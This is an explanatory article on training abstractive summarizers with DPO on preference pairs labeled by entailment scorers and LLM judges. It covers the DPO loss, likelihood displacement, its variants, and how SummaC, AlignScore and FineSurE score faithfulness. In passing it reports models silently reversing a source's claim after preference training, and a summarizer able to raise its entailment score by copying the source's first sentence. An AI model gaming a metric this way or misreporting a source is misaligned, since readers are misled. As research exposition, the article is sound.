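# Training summarizers on preferences labeled by automatic faithfulness scorers and LLM judges

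## What is an unfaithful summary, and what does this training try to change?

Automatic summarization turns a long text into a shorter one that keeps the main information. Early programs mostly used extraction, copying out the sentences that seemed most important. A large language model, which writes text piece by piece by estimating what is likely to come next, normally produces an *abstractive* summary, one in new words. New wording makes a summary shorter and easier to read, but it also leaves room for statements that have no basis in the source. Some researchers try to remove such statements by training the model on pairs of summaries, using an automatic scorer instead of a person to decide which summary in each pair is better.

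### Faithful and unfaithful summaries

A summary is *faithful* when the source text supports every statement in it. Some papers call this factual consistency. A single unsupported sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful, however good the rest is (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026, *Averaging Bias*). Faithfulness is different from truth, since a faithful summary of a mistaken article repeats the mistake, and an unfaithful summary can happen to be correct.

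An invented news item of four sentences makes this easier to follow:

> Brenfield city council closed the Mill Road bridge on Monday. Engineer Janet Pell had found cracks in two of its steel supports during a routine inspection. Repairs should take about six weeks, and council leader Tom Lund said the city would pay for them. Buses will cross the river at Station Street until the bridge reopens.

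Here are three possible summaries of it:

- Faithful: "Brenfield has closed the Mill Road bridge for about six weeks of repairs after engineer Janet Pell found cracks in its supports."
- Wrong name: "Brenfield has closed the Mill Road bridge for about six weeks of repairs after engineer Tom Lund found cracks in its supports."
- Unsupported cause: "Brenfield has closed the Mill Road bridge for about six weeks of repairs after heavy lorries cracked its supports."

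All three are fluent and on topic, and a reader who had not seen the article would have no reason to prefer one over another. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) distinguished the two kinds of error in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*. The wrong name is an *intrinsic* error, because it misuses material from the source. Tom Lund appears in the item as council leader, so the summary contradicts it. The lorries are an *extrinsic* error, an addition that the source does not support, though nothing in the item rules them out. Intrinsic errors usually contradict the source, but the definition is slightly wider. One model they examined called Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor" when the article only presented him as a likely candidate, and they counted this as intrinsic because the model had recombined the article's own terms.

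It is debatable whether every extrinsic addition is a fault. Journalists add background they know to be true, and Maynez and colleagues were willing to accept correct additions. But when they had annotators check the additions against Wikipedia and Google Search, over 90% were wrong. Treating every addition as a fault is also more practical, because checking a summary against its source is much less work than checking it against the world.

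Computational linguists describe that smaller job in terms of entailment. A text *entails* a statement if anyone who accepts the text would also have to accept the statement. Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of classifying pairs of texts as entailment, contradiction or neutral. In the bridge example, the item entails the faithful summary, contradicts the one with the wrong name, and is neutral on the one that mentions lorries. An *entailment scorer* is a model trained on this task that scores whether the source supports the summary. Maynez and colleagues found that entailment scores had a rank correlation of 0.43 with human judgments of faithfulness, compared with less than 0.2 for ROUGE, which counts the words a summary shares with a human-written one. A correlation of 0.43 is only moderate, but later researchers could use entailment scores as a training signal.

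How often current models write unfaithful summaries depends heavily on the source. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) built 940 pairs of documents for *Emergent Unfaithfulness*. The two documents in a pair follow one template and differ only in their central claim, which agrees with what language models take to be true in one version and conflicts with it in the other. When asked for a plain summary, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a faithful one for about 99% of the agreeing documents and 66.7% of the conflicting ones. An LLM judge (a large language model prompted to rate summaries) labeled the results and counted refusals as failures. On the safety-related topics, Claude mostly failed by refusing (46.6% of cases) and very rarely by silently reversing the claim (1.3%), so the failures on conflicting documents include many refusals.

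Error rates are much lower on ordinary articles, but a low average there does not carry over to difficult ones. *HalluLens* (2025) reports that many leading models already had error rates below 5% in December 2024 on a public summarization leaderboard run by the company Vectara. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) reports human labels for 750 summaries, written by ten models from 75 articles picked for difficulty. Of these summaries, 396 contained contradictory or unsupported information of a kind the annotators considered unwanted. The selection inflates that number, since automatic error detectors often disagreed on these articles, and the models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are no longer recent.

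### Why supervised fine-tuning leaves the errors in

The usual way to make a summarizer is *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT). Developers take a model that has already learned general language and show it thousands of sources, each with a *reference summary*, the human-written one that comes with the dataset. Training then adjusts the model to make each reference more probable. For a source $x$ and a reference made of the tokens (words or pieces of words) $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the quantity to minimize is

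$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x),$$

where $p_\theta$ is the model's probability for the next token given the source and the tokens before it.

This sum gives no extra weight to the tokens that determine whether a summary is faithful. If the reference for the bridge item is the faithful summary, the loss penalizes a low probability on "Janet Pell" exactly as it penalizes a low probability on a harmless phrase like "about six weeks of". SFT also never shows the model that the wrong-name summary is wrong. Raising the probability of "Janet" lowers that of every alternative at that position, but the loss doesn't single out "Tom", which is a much more likely mistake than a random word. A model can therefore reach a good likelihood and still assign a fairly high probability to a fluent, unfaithful sentence.

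The reference summaries are also part of the problem. Maynez and colleagues sampled 500 articles from XSum, a large dataset of BBC news, and had three trained annotators mark unsupported words in the summaries. In 76.9% of the human-written references, all three annotators agreed on at least one such word. Most of these were extrinsic errors, because XSum uses the introductory sentences of each article as the summary and the rest as the source. The introduction often contains a date or a first name that appears nowhere else. The journalist knew this detail, so it was presumably true, but a model fine-tuned on such pairs learns to add details that are not in the source and has to guess them. Between 73.1% and 79.3% of the summaries from the four systems in the study contained errors. Those systems are now outdated, but XSum is still in use. Other datasets have the same weakness. Work cited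 in *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning* (2025) found that references in established datasets often rate poorly on consistency, among other qualities.

Further supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on reference summaries does not reliably make a model's summaries more faithful. Choi, Chae and colleagues (2024), in *Model-based Preference Optimization in Abstractive Summarization without Human Feedback*, took three fine-tuned models on two datasets and continued SFT on additional reference summaries. AlignScore, an automatic score of how well the source supports the summary, with a maximum of 100, fell in four of the six cases. For GPT-J, an open six-billion-parameter model, it fell from 89.21 to 87.29 on Reddit posts.

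### Why ordinary human preferences are a weak remedy

Instead of learning by imitation, a summarizer can learn from comparisons. A preference pair consists of two summaries of the same source, the better one labeled *chosen* and the worse one *rejected*, and training moves the model toward the chosen one. In the classic version, people label the pairs by picking the summary they prefer overall. But an overall preference reflects many qualities, and faithfulness is only a small part of it.

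*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) measured how much different errors lower people's ratings of a response. The study took prompts from three datasets, one of them a collection of news articles to summarize, and gathered 900 distinct outputs from four language models and the human references. One group of crowdworkers checked each output for ten possible errors, such as bad grammar, repetition and refusing a reasonable request. Two of the ten were factual error and "inconsistency", which covers unfaithful responses that misrepresent or change information in the request. A different group rated the same outputs from 1 to 5 for overall quality, using whatever criteria they thought important. A regression then estimated how much each error lowered the overall rating. Refusal lowered it most, while factual errors and inconsistency lowered it much less.

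Effort probably explains part of this, since a reader can spot a refusal at a glance but has to go back to the article to find a wrong name. The workers agreed closely on which responses were refusals (0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement) and much less on which contained factual errors (0.64).

In a further experiment, Hosking and colleagues used hidden instructions to make the models write in an assertive or a hesitant tone, and annotated a subset of the outputs themselves as a benchmark. Crowdworkers found fewer factual errors and inconsistencies than the researchers did, and they missed more of them when the text was assertive. Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality ratings at 0.68, though this does not establish which causes which. The researchers' own annotations are an imperfect benchmark, summarization was one of three tasks, and the models date from 2023, so the exact weights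 may not apply to current systems. But the underlying problem does not depend on the model, because an error such as "Engineer Tom Lund found cracks" reads just as confidently as the correct version.

Human labels can miss errors even when people are asked only about faithfulness. Zhang and colleagues compared human labels for whole summaries with sentence-by-sentence verdicts from five LLM judges, on four benchmarks. If people applied the strict rule, their label should follow the worst sentence in the summary. Instead, it followed the average sentence more closely with all five judges on two benchmarks, and with three of the five on the other two. In summaries that people had labeled faithful but in which all five judges objected to some sentence, the researchers' manual check upheld 61 of 78 objections. It seems the original labelers had accepted summaries that were mostly right.

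Training results fit with this. Choi and colleagues compared versions of GPT-J on Reddit posts. The version trained only with SFT scored 89.21 on AlignScore. Further training on human preference pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the chosen summary relative to the rejected one, brought the score to 88.12. Reinforcement learning on human preferences brought it to 83.10. The drop with DPO is small enough to ignore, but neither method improved the score.

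General preference training can even make a model less faithful. Zahraei and colleagues found that the open model Tulu-3 70B was faithful on 90.9% of the safety-related material after SFT, but on only 36.3% after DPO on general preference data. The share of summaries that reversed the source's claim without any signal rose from 6.2% to 46.9%. Zahraei and colleagues suggest that the preference pairs mark a faithful report of a harmful claim as the worse answer. This cannot be the whole explanation, since DPO still widened the gap between agreeable and conflicting sources by 11.5 percentage points in a controlled run without the safety data. Either way, DPO trains a model to favor the kind of answer labeled as better, and these labels were not chosen for faithfulness.

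### The method in four steps

Training on automatic labels keeps the comparison and replaces the person. Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026), in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, describe a version that needs nothing but source documents, with no references and no human raters. Its outline is common to most of the work in this area:

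1. Sample summaries. The summarizer writes two or more summaries of each source. For the bridge item these might be the faithful summary and the wrong-name summary.
2. Score them. An entailment scorer or an LLM judge compares each summary with the source. Suppose that the scorer gives 0.93 to the faithful summary and 0.04 to the one with Tom Lund as engineer.
3. Form pairs. The higher score makes a summary the chosen one, and the lower score makes the other the rejected one. Ye and colleagues use two scorers and apply an *agreement filter*, which keeps a pair only if both scorers prefer the same summary.
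4. Train. DPO shifts probability from the rejected summary toward the chosen one, measured against a frozen copy of the model, the *reference model*, which keeps the summarizer from drifting too far.

The important difference from SFT is that the model's own mistake appears in training, labeled as the rejected summary. The chosen and rejected bridge summaries differ only in the engineer's name. But the quality of the training now depends on the scorer. Maynez and colleagues pointed out one weakness of entailment as a target. A document always entails its own first sentence, so a summarizer can score well by copying it.

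Most of the experiments take their sources from six public datasets:

- XSum has about 227,000 BBC articles, each with a one-sentence summary by the journalist who wrote it.
- CNN/DailyMail pairs news articles with the longer story highlights that the two outlets published alongside them.
- TL;DR contains Reddit posts and the short summaries that their writers added; Ye and colleagues give average lengths of 313 words for a post and 31 for a summary.
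- DialogSum consists of short everyday conversations with summaries by annotators.
- MediaSum is a large collection of interview transcripts from broadcast media.
- MeetingBank contains transcripts of city council meetings, which are much longer than the other sources.

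## How does DPO turn a pair of summaries into a change in the model?

Training needs a number that gets smaller as the model improves, and DPO computes one from a pair of summaries and the scorer's label for which is better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) derived it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a shortcut for reinforcement learning from human feedback. In that method, developers train a separate reward model to predict which outputs people prefer, then train the language model by trial and error to write outputs with a high predicted reward. DPO trains the language model directly on stored pairs, without a reward model or trial and error.

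### From a preference to a loss

The derivation starts from a model of preference that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each summary $y$ of a source $x$ has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, a number for how good it is, and that the summary with the higher reward wins more often. For a chosen summary $y_w$ and a rejected summary $y_l$,

$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

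where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Equal rewards give each summary a probability of 0.5, and a lead of 2 gives the better one 0.88.

Suppose for a moment that the rewards were known. The model $\pi$ should then write summaries with a high reward without moving too far from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. In symbols, it should maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

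The KL term is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the summaries that the new model writes. It is zero when the two models are identical, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving away. This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The best model multiplies each summary's old probability by a factor that grows with its reward, then divides by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities add up to 1. $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible summary, and there are far too many summaries to compute it.

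The main idea of Rafailov and colleagues was to read this equation backwards and solve it for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Both summaries have the same source, so the $Z(x)$ terms cancel. Write $\Delta_\theta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ for the change in a summary's log-probability since training began. The probability that the chosen summary wins is then $\sigma(m)$, with the margin $m = \beta\,[\Delta_\theta(y_w) - \Delta_\theta(y_l)]$, and the DPO loss for the pair is

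$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(m).$$

Training minimizes the average of this over all pairs. It needs only four numbers per pair, the log-probability of each summary under each model.

The reference model corrects for differences in probability that existed before training. For example, a long summary usually has a lower probability than a short one because it has more tokens, and subtracting the reference model's log-probability removes this difference. In most summarization work, including that of Choi and colleagues, the reference model is the SFT model.

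A smaller $\beta$ lets the trained model move further from the reference model. In the exact solution, a reward lead of 1 multiplies the odds of the better summary by about 7 when $\beta$ is 0.5, and by about 22,000 when $\beta$ is 0.1. Choi and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.5, as did Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) in *TrueBrief*, a study of small summarizers.

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that the worse summary sometimes wins, which fits automatic labels poorly because an entailment scorer gives the same pair the same label every time. No finite reward difference produces a probability of exactly 1, so widening the difference always lowers the loss. In practice, the learning rate, the number of training steps and the shrinking updates described next limit the change.

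### A worked example

Suppose $\beta = 0.5$ and, of the two bridge summaries, the faithful one is chosen and the one that names Tom Lund as the engineer is rejected. At the start of training, the model equals its reference copy, so both changes in log-probability are zero. If training then raises the chosen summary's log-probability by 1.0 and lowers the rejected one's by 3.0, the chosen summary becomes about 2.7 times as probable as before and the rejected one about a twentieth as probable. The margin is $0.5 \times (1.0 + 3.0) = 2.0$.

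| | Start | Chosen rises | Both fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in chosen log-probability | 0 | +1.0 | −2.0 |
| Change in rejected log-probability | 0 | −3.0 | −6.0 |
| Margin | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Loss | 0.693 | 0.127 | 0.127 |
| Weight on the next update | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The weight in the last row comes from the gradient of the loss, which determines the direction and size of each update:

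$$\nabla L_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big].$$

An update pushes the probability of the chosen summary up and that of the rejected one down, with strength $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$. This strength falls from 0.25 to about 0.06 as the model learns the pair, so training shifts toward pairs the model still gets wrong. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting can make a model degenerate.

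The same weighting makes wrong labels harmful. If the scorer had mistakenly ranked the Tom Lund summary higher and the model favored the other summary by a margin of 2.0, the loss would be 2.127 and the weight 0.44. DPO pushes hardest on the pairs where the label contradicts the model, whether the label is a useful correction or a scorer's mistake.

In the bridge pair, the margin comes mostly from the engineer's name. A summary's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. Both summaries open with the same words, up to "after engineer", so those terms cancel in the margin. The first tokens that differ are "Janet" and "Tom". The closing words, "found cracks in its supports", follow different names, so their terms don't cancel exactly, but they contribute little if the model gives them about the same probability after either name.

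### The label says only which summary won

The DPO loss depends on which summary was preferred, but not on why or by how much. Scores of 0.93 and 0.04 produce the same training pair as scores of 0.51 and 0.49. If the two summaries differ in several ways, DPO learns all the differences together.

Suppose the chosen summary were just "Brenfield has closed the Mill Road bridge" and the rejected one were the full sentence with the wrong engineer. The label is right, but the update also lowers the probability of "for about six weeks of repairs", which is true and useful. One such pair does little harm, but if the chosen summaries are shorter across thousands of pairs, the model can reduce its loss by writing less, without learning to get names right.

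This worry is realistic because automatic scores vary with length. Lakara and colleagues found that faithfulness falls as summaries get longer, since a longer summary has more chances to contain an error. An LLM judge can instead favor longer summaries. When Rafailov and colleagues asked GPT-4 only which summary better covered the important information, it preferred longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. Adding conciseness to the question brought its judgments closer to people's. The same loss could therefore train a model to write shorter summaries or padded ones, depending on the labeler.

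One remedy is to make the two summaries as alike as possible except for the facts. Ye and colleagues do this by, for example, taking the two most probable outputs of beam search, a procedure that tracks several candidate summaries as it writes. Lakara and colleagues insert errors into a good summary while keeping its style. They warn that inserting errors carelessly may teach the model the style of the chosen summaries instead of their faithfulness.

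### How the chosen summary can become less likely

In the last column of the table, the chosen summary's probability has fallen by about 86%, yet the loss is exactly as low as when its probability rose, because DPO rewards only the gap between the two summaries' changes in log-probability. Pal and colleagues reported in 2024 that the chosen output's probability often falls during training. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) named this likelihood displacement.

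The gradient explains how it happens. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two log-probabilities. A small update of size $\eta$ changes the chosen summary's log-probability by approximately

$$\eta\,\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big(\|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l\big).$$

The first term raises the probability of the chosen summary. The second lowers it as a side effect of reducing the probability of the rejected one, and is large when the two summaries depend on the same parameters in the same way. If the second term is larger than the first, both summaries become less likely.

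Razin and colleagues isolated the effect with single-word answers. They trained small models on one statement at a time, asking whether the model agreed with it. When they trained OLMo-1B, an open one-billion-parameter model, to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" gained. They attribute this to the update moving the model along the difference between the two words. Subtracting "Never" from "No" removes much of what they share, including the negative meaning, and what remains can point toward "Yes". In a more practical test, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs whose outputs were most similar in the model's internal representation largely prevented the drop.

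The effect also appears on held-out data. After Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3-8B on general chat preferences in *DPO-Shift*, both chosen and rejected answers in a held-out test set were less probable on average. The drop also seems to continue with further training. In the experiments of *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026), 99.63% of the chosen responses that lost probability in the first pass through the data kept losing it in each of the next three.

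Studies disagree somewhat about whether training on a single pair is enough to lower the probability of the chosen response. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that one update on one pair raised that probability as intended, and suggests that the fall comes from spillover between similar responses in larger datasets. Razin and colleagues saw the fall with a single prompt, but over a whole training run and with one-word answers. Spillover and an effect within single pairs could both contribute.

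For summaries, the effect of displacement depends on where the lost probability goes. If it moves from "engineer Janet Pell found cracks" to "an engineer found cracks", the summary is vaguer but still faithful. If it moves to "council leader Janet Pell", training has replaced one error with another. Near-identical pairs help separate the facts from length and style, but they may also increase displacement, since similar outputs are the most prone to it. This risk may be smaller than it sounds, because Razin and colleagues measured similarity inside the model and found that overlap in wording was a poor predictor. Ye and colleagues trained on closely worded pairs and never encountered catastrophic forgetting (a sudden loss of earlier abilities), although this does not rule out a smaller fall in probability. None of the displacement experiments described here used summaries, so a developer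 would do best to track the chosen summaries' log-probabilities and, more importantly, the faithfulness of newly written summaries.

Yang and colleagues propose a small fix, which is to multiply the rejected summary's term by a factor between 0 and 1 so that lowering that summary's probability reduces the loss by less. With a factor of 0.75, the table's second column would have a margin of 1.625 and its last column only 1.25, so the loss is now lower in the second column, where the chosen summary becomes more likely. The factor also weakens the separation between chosen and rejected outputs, and they recommend keeping it close to 1.

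### Variants and what they repair

Researchers have proposed many other losses to address particular weaknesses of DPO. Of the ones below, only Add-DPO and PL-DPO come with tests on summarization. The evidence for the rest comes from chat, mathematics, question answering and biographies, mostly tasks where the model answers from memory, with no source to be faithful to.

**KTO.** DPO needs two summaries of the same source, one better than the other. If every sampled summary of an article is faithful, there is no pair and the article is wasted. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, replaced pairs with single outputs labeled good or bad. The name stands for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, after the psychologists whose theory of how people weigh gains and losses inspired it. In the notation used above, and with the default weights, the losses are

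$$L_{\text{good}} = 1 - \sigma\big(\beta(\Delta_\theta(y) - z_0)\big), \qquad L_{\text{bad}} = 1 - \sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - \Delta_\theta(y))\big),$$

where $z_0$ is an estimate of how far the model as a whole has drifted from the reference model. A good output has to gain more than this general drift to count as progress.

KTO would suit an entailment scorer, which already scores summaries one at a time, so a threshold is enough to produce the labels. KTO also works with imbalanced data. With Llama-7B, Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded up to 90% of the good examples and still outperformed DPO. Because each output has its own loss, KTO can distinguish two cases that DPO treats as equal, one where the chosen summary becomes more likely and one where both summaries become less likely. With $\beta = 0.5$ and $z_0 = 0$, the two KTO losses add up to 0.56 in the first case and 0.78 in the second.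 Ethayarajh and colleagues note that good outputs can still become less likely if the learning rate is too high.

KTO's updates also shrink toward zero for examples that are extremely hard for the model to fit, whereas DPO's grow to their maximum. This protects against a scorer's mistakes, but it also means that the model can learn almost nothing from a hard example whose label is correct. The original tests of KTO used chat data and benchmarks of mathematics, code and knowledge. *MR-Align* (2025) later applied KTO to the factual accuracy of reasoning models.

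**Add-DPO and PL-DPO.** One rejected summary shows the model one way of being wrong, but the bridge item has at least two, the wrong engineer and the invented lorries. Lakara and colleagues tested whether a model learns more from several rejected summaries at once. They paired each chosen summary with three rejected ones containing increasing amounts of unsupported material. Add-DPO keeps the DPO formula but replaces the single rejected term with an average over the rejected summaries. With an average, though, one heavily suppressed summary can compensate for two to which the model still gives high probability.

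PL-DPO goes back to the preference model itself. The Plackett-Luce model extends Bradley and Terry's from two candidates to many, and gives the probability that the chosen summary comes first as

$$\frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + \sum_i e^{r(x,y_{l_i})}}.$$

A rejected summary that remains likely dominates the sum, so making the others unlikely does not compensate for it. The original Plackett-Luce model ranks all the candidates, but Lakara and colleagues modified it to leave the rejected summaries unranked among themselves. In their tests on Qwen2.5 models, plain DPO with a single rejected summary did at least as well on faithfulness as either variant.

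**Mask-DPO.** A chosen summary can still contain errors. DPO raises the probability of every sentence in it, including false ones, and lowers the probability of every sentence in the rejected summary, including true ones. *Mask-DPO* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that $\Delta_\theta(y)$ is a sum over sentences. An automatic annotator marks each sentence as correct or incorrect, and the loss keeps only the correct sentences of the chosen output and the incorrect sentences of the rejected one. This changes nothing for one-sentence summaries, such as those in XSum, when the chosen sentence is faithful and the rejected one is not. It could matter more for longer summaries, but Gu and colleagues tested it only on questions and biographies.

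They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on questions and tested it on new topics. The share of correct sentences rose from 49.19% to 68.44% with plain DPO and to 77.53% with masking. The annotator that scored these results had also labeled the training data. On FactScore, a separate metric, masking had a smaller advantage over plain DPO, 25.56% against 23.43%. On biographies, a task absent from training, FactScore rose from 30.29% to 39.39%. But the average number of correct facts per biography fell from 16.83 to 12.16, so part of that gain came from stating fewer facts.

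**F-DPO.** This method, from Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, starts from existing preference data in which people or models may have chosen the less accurate answer. Each answer gets a label $h$, 0 for factual and 1 for hallucinated. If the chosen answer is hallucinated and the rejected one is factual, F-DPO swaps them. It then subtracts a penalty from the margin of every pair that has a factual winner and a hallucinated loser:

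$$L_{\text{F-DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(m - \beta\lambda\,(h_l - h_w)\big).$$

All other pairs keep the ordinary DPO loss. Swapping has no use when a faithfulness scorer labeled the pairs, because the scorer would already have put the factual answer first. The penalty could still help with those pairs, because it restores some information that DPO discards, namely whether the winner was factually right or just better on other grounds.

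In the main experiments $\lambda$ was 100. In the worked example, this would change the margin from 2.0 to −48, and the weight on the next update would stay at its maximum of 0.5 instead of falling to 0.06. For these pairs, F-DPO nearly switches off the mechanism that slows DPO down. The work of Rafailov and colleagues suggests that this would cause problems, but Chaduvula and colleagues report only a slight loss of helpfulness, in one of seven models. That model, Qwen3-8B, had a hallucination rate of 42.4% before training, 30.2% after standard DPO and 8.4% after F-DPO.

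GPT-4o-mini both labeled the training data and graded these results, so the scores would not reveal errors it consistently misses, as Chaduvula and colleagues acknowledge. TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, provides more independent evidence. On its version with one correct choice per question, Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy rose from a baseline of 50.0% to 58.5% with F-DPO, but fell below the baseline to 47.2% with standard DPO.

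## How do entailment scorers and LLM judges decide which summary is more faithful?

Every DPO label comes from two scores, one for each summary of a source. An entailment scorer computes them with a small classifier and some arithmetic, and an LLM judge produces them from a prompt. Researchers mostly test both methods by their agreement with human annotators. But a training label depends on ordering two summaries of the same source correctly, and a method can do well on one of these tasks and badly on the other.

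### How an entailment scorer works

The obvious way to use an NLI model is to give it the whole source and the whole summary and read off the probability of entailment. This often works badly. Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, print a summary whose last sentence has no support in the source, yet an NLI model put the probability of entailment at 0.91. Such models learn mostly from pairs of single sentences, so a long document is unfamiliar input. Laban and colleagues therefore split both texts:

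1. Cut the source and the summary into sentences.
2. Run the NLI model on every combination of one source sentence and one summary sentence, and keep the entailment probability.
3. For each summary sentence, take the highest of these probabilities, which comes from the source sentence that supports it best.
4. Average these best values over the summary.

Their example has four source sentences and three summary sentences. Each row of the table shows how strongly the four source sentences support one summary sentence:

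| | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 | Source 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary 1 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.43 | 0.00 |
| Summary 2 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Summary 3 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

Write $E_{ij}$ for the probability that source sentence $i$ entails summary sentence $j$. For a summary of $N$ sentences, the score is

$$S(y) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \max_i E_{ij}.$$

The best values for the three summary sentences are 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, which average 0.67. The 0.04 belongs to the sentence with the error, and deleting that sentence raises the score to 0.985. The increase is correct here, but the formula does not reward completeness.

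This simple version, SummaC-ZS, uses only the highest value in each row, which makes it sensitive to the stray high values that NLI models sometimes produce. SummaC-Conv uses the whole row. It sorts the probabilities into 50 equal bins between 0 and 1, counts how many fall into each, and combines the counts using 50 learned weights. With five bins instead of 50, the first row above would become the counts 2, 0, 1, 0, 1. SummaC-Conv also averages the results over the summary's sentences. Laban and colleagues fitted the weights on 10,000 artificial examples.

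On six datasets of human-labeled summaries, SummaC-Conv reached a *balanced accuracy* of 74.4% and SummaC-ZS 72.1%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faithful summaries that a method accepts and the share of unfaithful ones that it flags, so guessing gives 50%. The benefit of splitting texts into sentences depended on the NLI model. With a model trained on MNLI, a standard NLI dataset, SummaC-ZS rose from 56.4% on whole texts to 70.3% on single sentences. With one also trained on VitaminC, a fact-checking dataset, it scored 72.1% either way.

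Splitting the source into sentences also causes a problem when a summary sentence combines facts from several of them. The faithful summary of the bridge item takes the closure from the first sentence of the source, Janet Pell and the cracks from the second, and the six weeks from the third. No single source sentence entails all of that, so SummaC could give it a low score, as it would the wrong-name summary. Noise might then decide which of them becomes the chosen summary. To address this problem, Laban and colleagues tried blocks of two source sentences, but that raised SummaC-Conv only from 74.4% to 74.7%.

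AlignScore, which Zha and colleagues published in 2023, splits the source into larger chunks of about 350 tokens and the summary into sentences. Like SummaC-ZS, it takes the highest chunk score for each sentence and averages those scores. The whole bridge item fits into one chunk, so the classifier receives the three facts together. The classifier is also broader than an NLI model because Zha and colleagues trained it on several tasks that test whether one text agrees with another, including paraphrase detection and fact checking.

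FactCC does no splitting or averaging. Kryściński and colleagues used rules to make a million training examples from correct sentences. Some rules preserved a sentence's meaning, for example by paraphrasing it, and others changed it, for example by negating it. They then trained a classifier to tell the two kinds apart, given the document. It learned those artificial errors better than real ones. In Laban and colleagues' tests, it had a balanced accuracy of 75.9% on the FactCC project's own test data and 57.6% on summaries of XSum articles. SummaC-Conv uses the same artificial data, but only to fit its 50 weights.

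SBERTScore turns sentences into vectors that represent their meaning and measures how close the summary's vectors are to the source's, without testing entailment. A summary about something else scores low, but "engineer Tom Lund found cracks" is likely to be very close to the sentence about Janet Pell, because nearly everything except the name matches. Ye and colleagues use SBERTScore and SummaC-Conv as the two scorers in their agreement filter. They chose them partly for speed and admit that both are slightly weaker than the best alternatives. They left out a third kind of scorer, which generates questions from the summary and checks whether the source gives the same answers, partly because it is slow.

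Speed matters because a training set can need hundreds of thousands of scores. Laban and colleagues found that, on one graphics card, SummaC scored about 430 documents per minute, FactCC scored 13,900, and the question-based methods scored between 20 and 40. At 430 documents per minute, SummaC would take about 16 hours to score two summaries for each of the 204,045 articles in XSum's training set.

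### Three ways to use an LLM as a judge

**One rating.** The simplest prompt contains the source, the summary and a scale, and the model answers with a number. *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization* (Ri, Deas and McKeown, 2025) uses a scale from 1 (unfaithful) to 5 (perfectly faithful), briefly defines each level, and tells the model to list the summary's claims and check each one before answering. A summary earns a 5 only if it includes all the main arguments and adds nothing unsupported, so the score measures completeness as well as faithfulness.

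Such scales are also coarse. Song, Yun and colleagues (2024) point out in *Learning to Summarize from LLM-generated Feedback* that ratings tend to cluster at the top of the scale, and that DPO can't learn from a pair of summaries that both get a 4.

**A verdict on each sentence.** FineSurE, an earlier method by Song and others, has the LLM decide for every sentence whether the source supports it. The score is the share of supported sentences:

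$$F(y) = \frac{\text{number of sentences in } y \text{ that the source supports}}{\text{number of sentences in } y}.$$

A longer summary of the bridge item might read: "Brenfield has closed the Mill Road bridge. Engineer Tom Lund found cracks in its supports. Repairs should take about six weeks." The source supports the first and third sentences, so $F = 2/3$, or about 0.67. If the second sentence named Janet Pell instead, $F$ would be 1. The strict definition of faithfulness would count the version with Tom Lund as unfaithful, but $F$ is more useful for making pairs because it can also rank two summaries that both contain errors.

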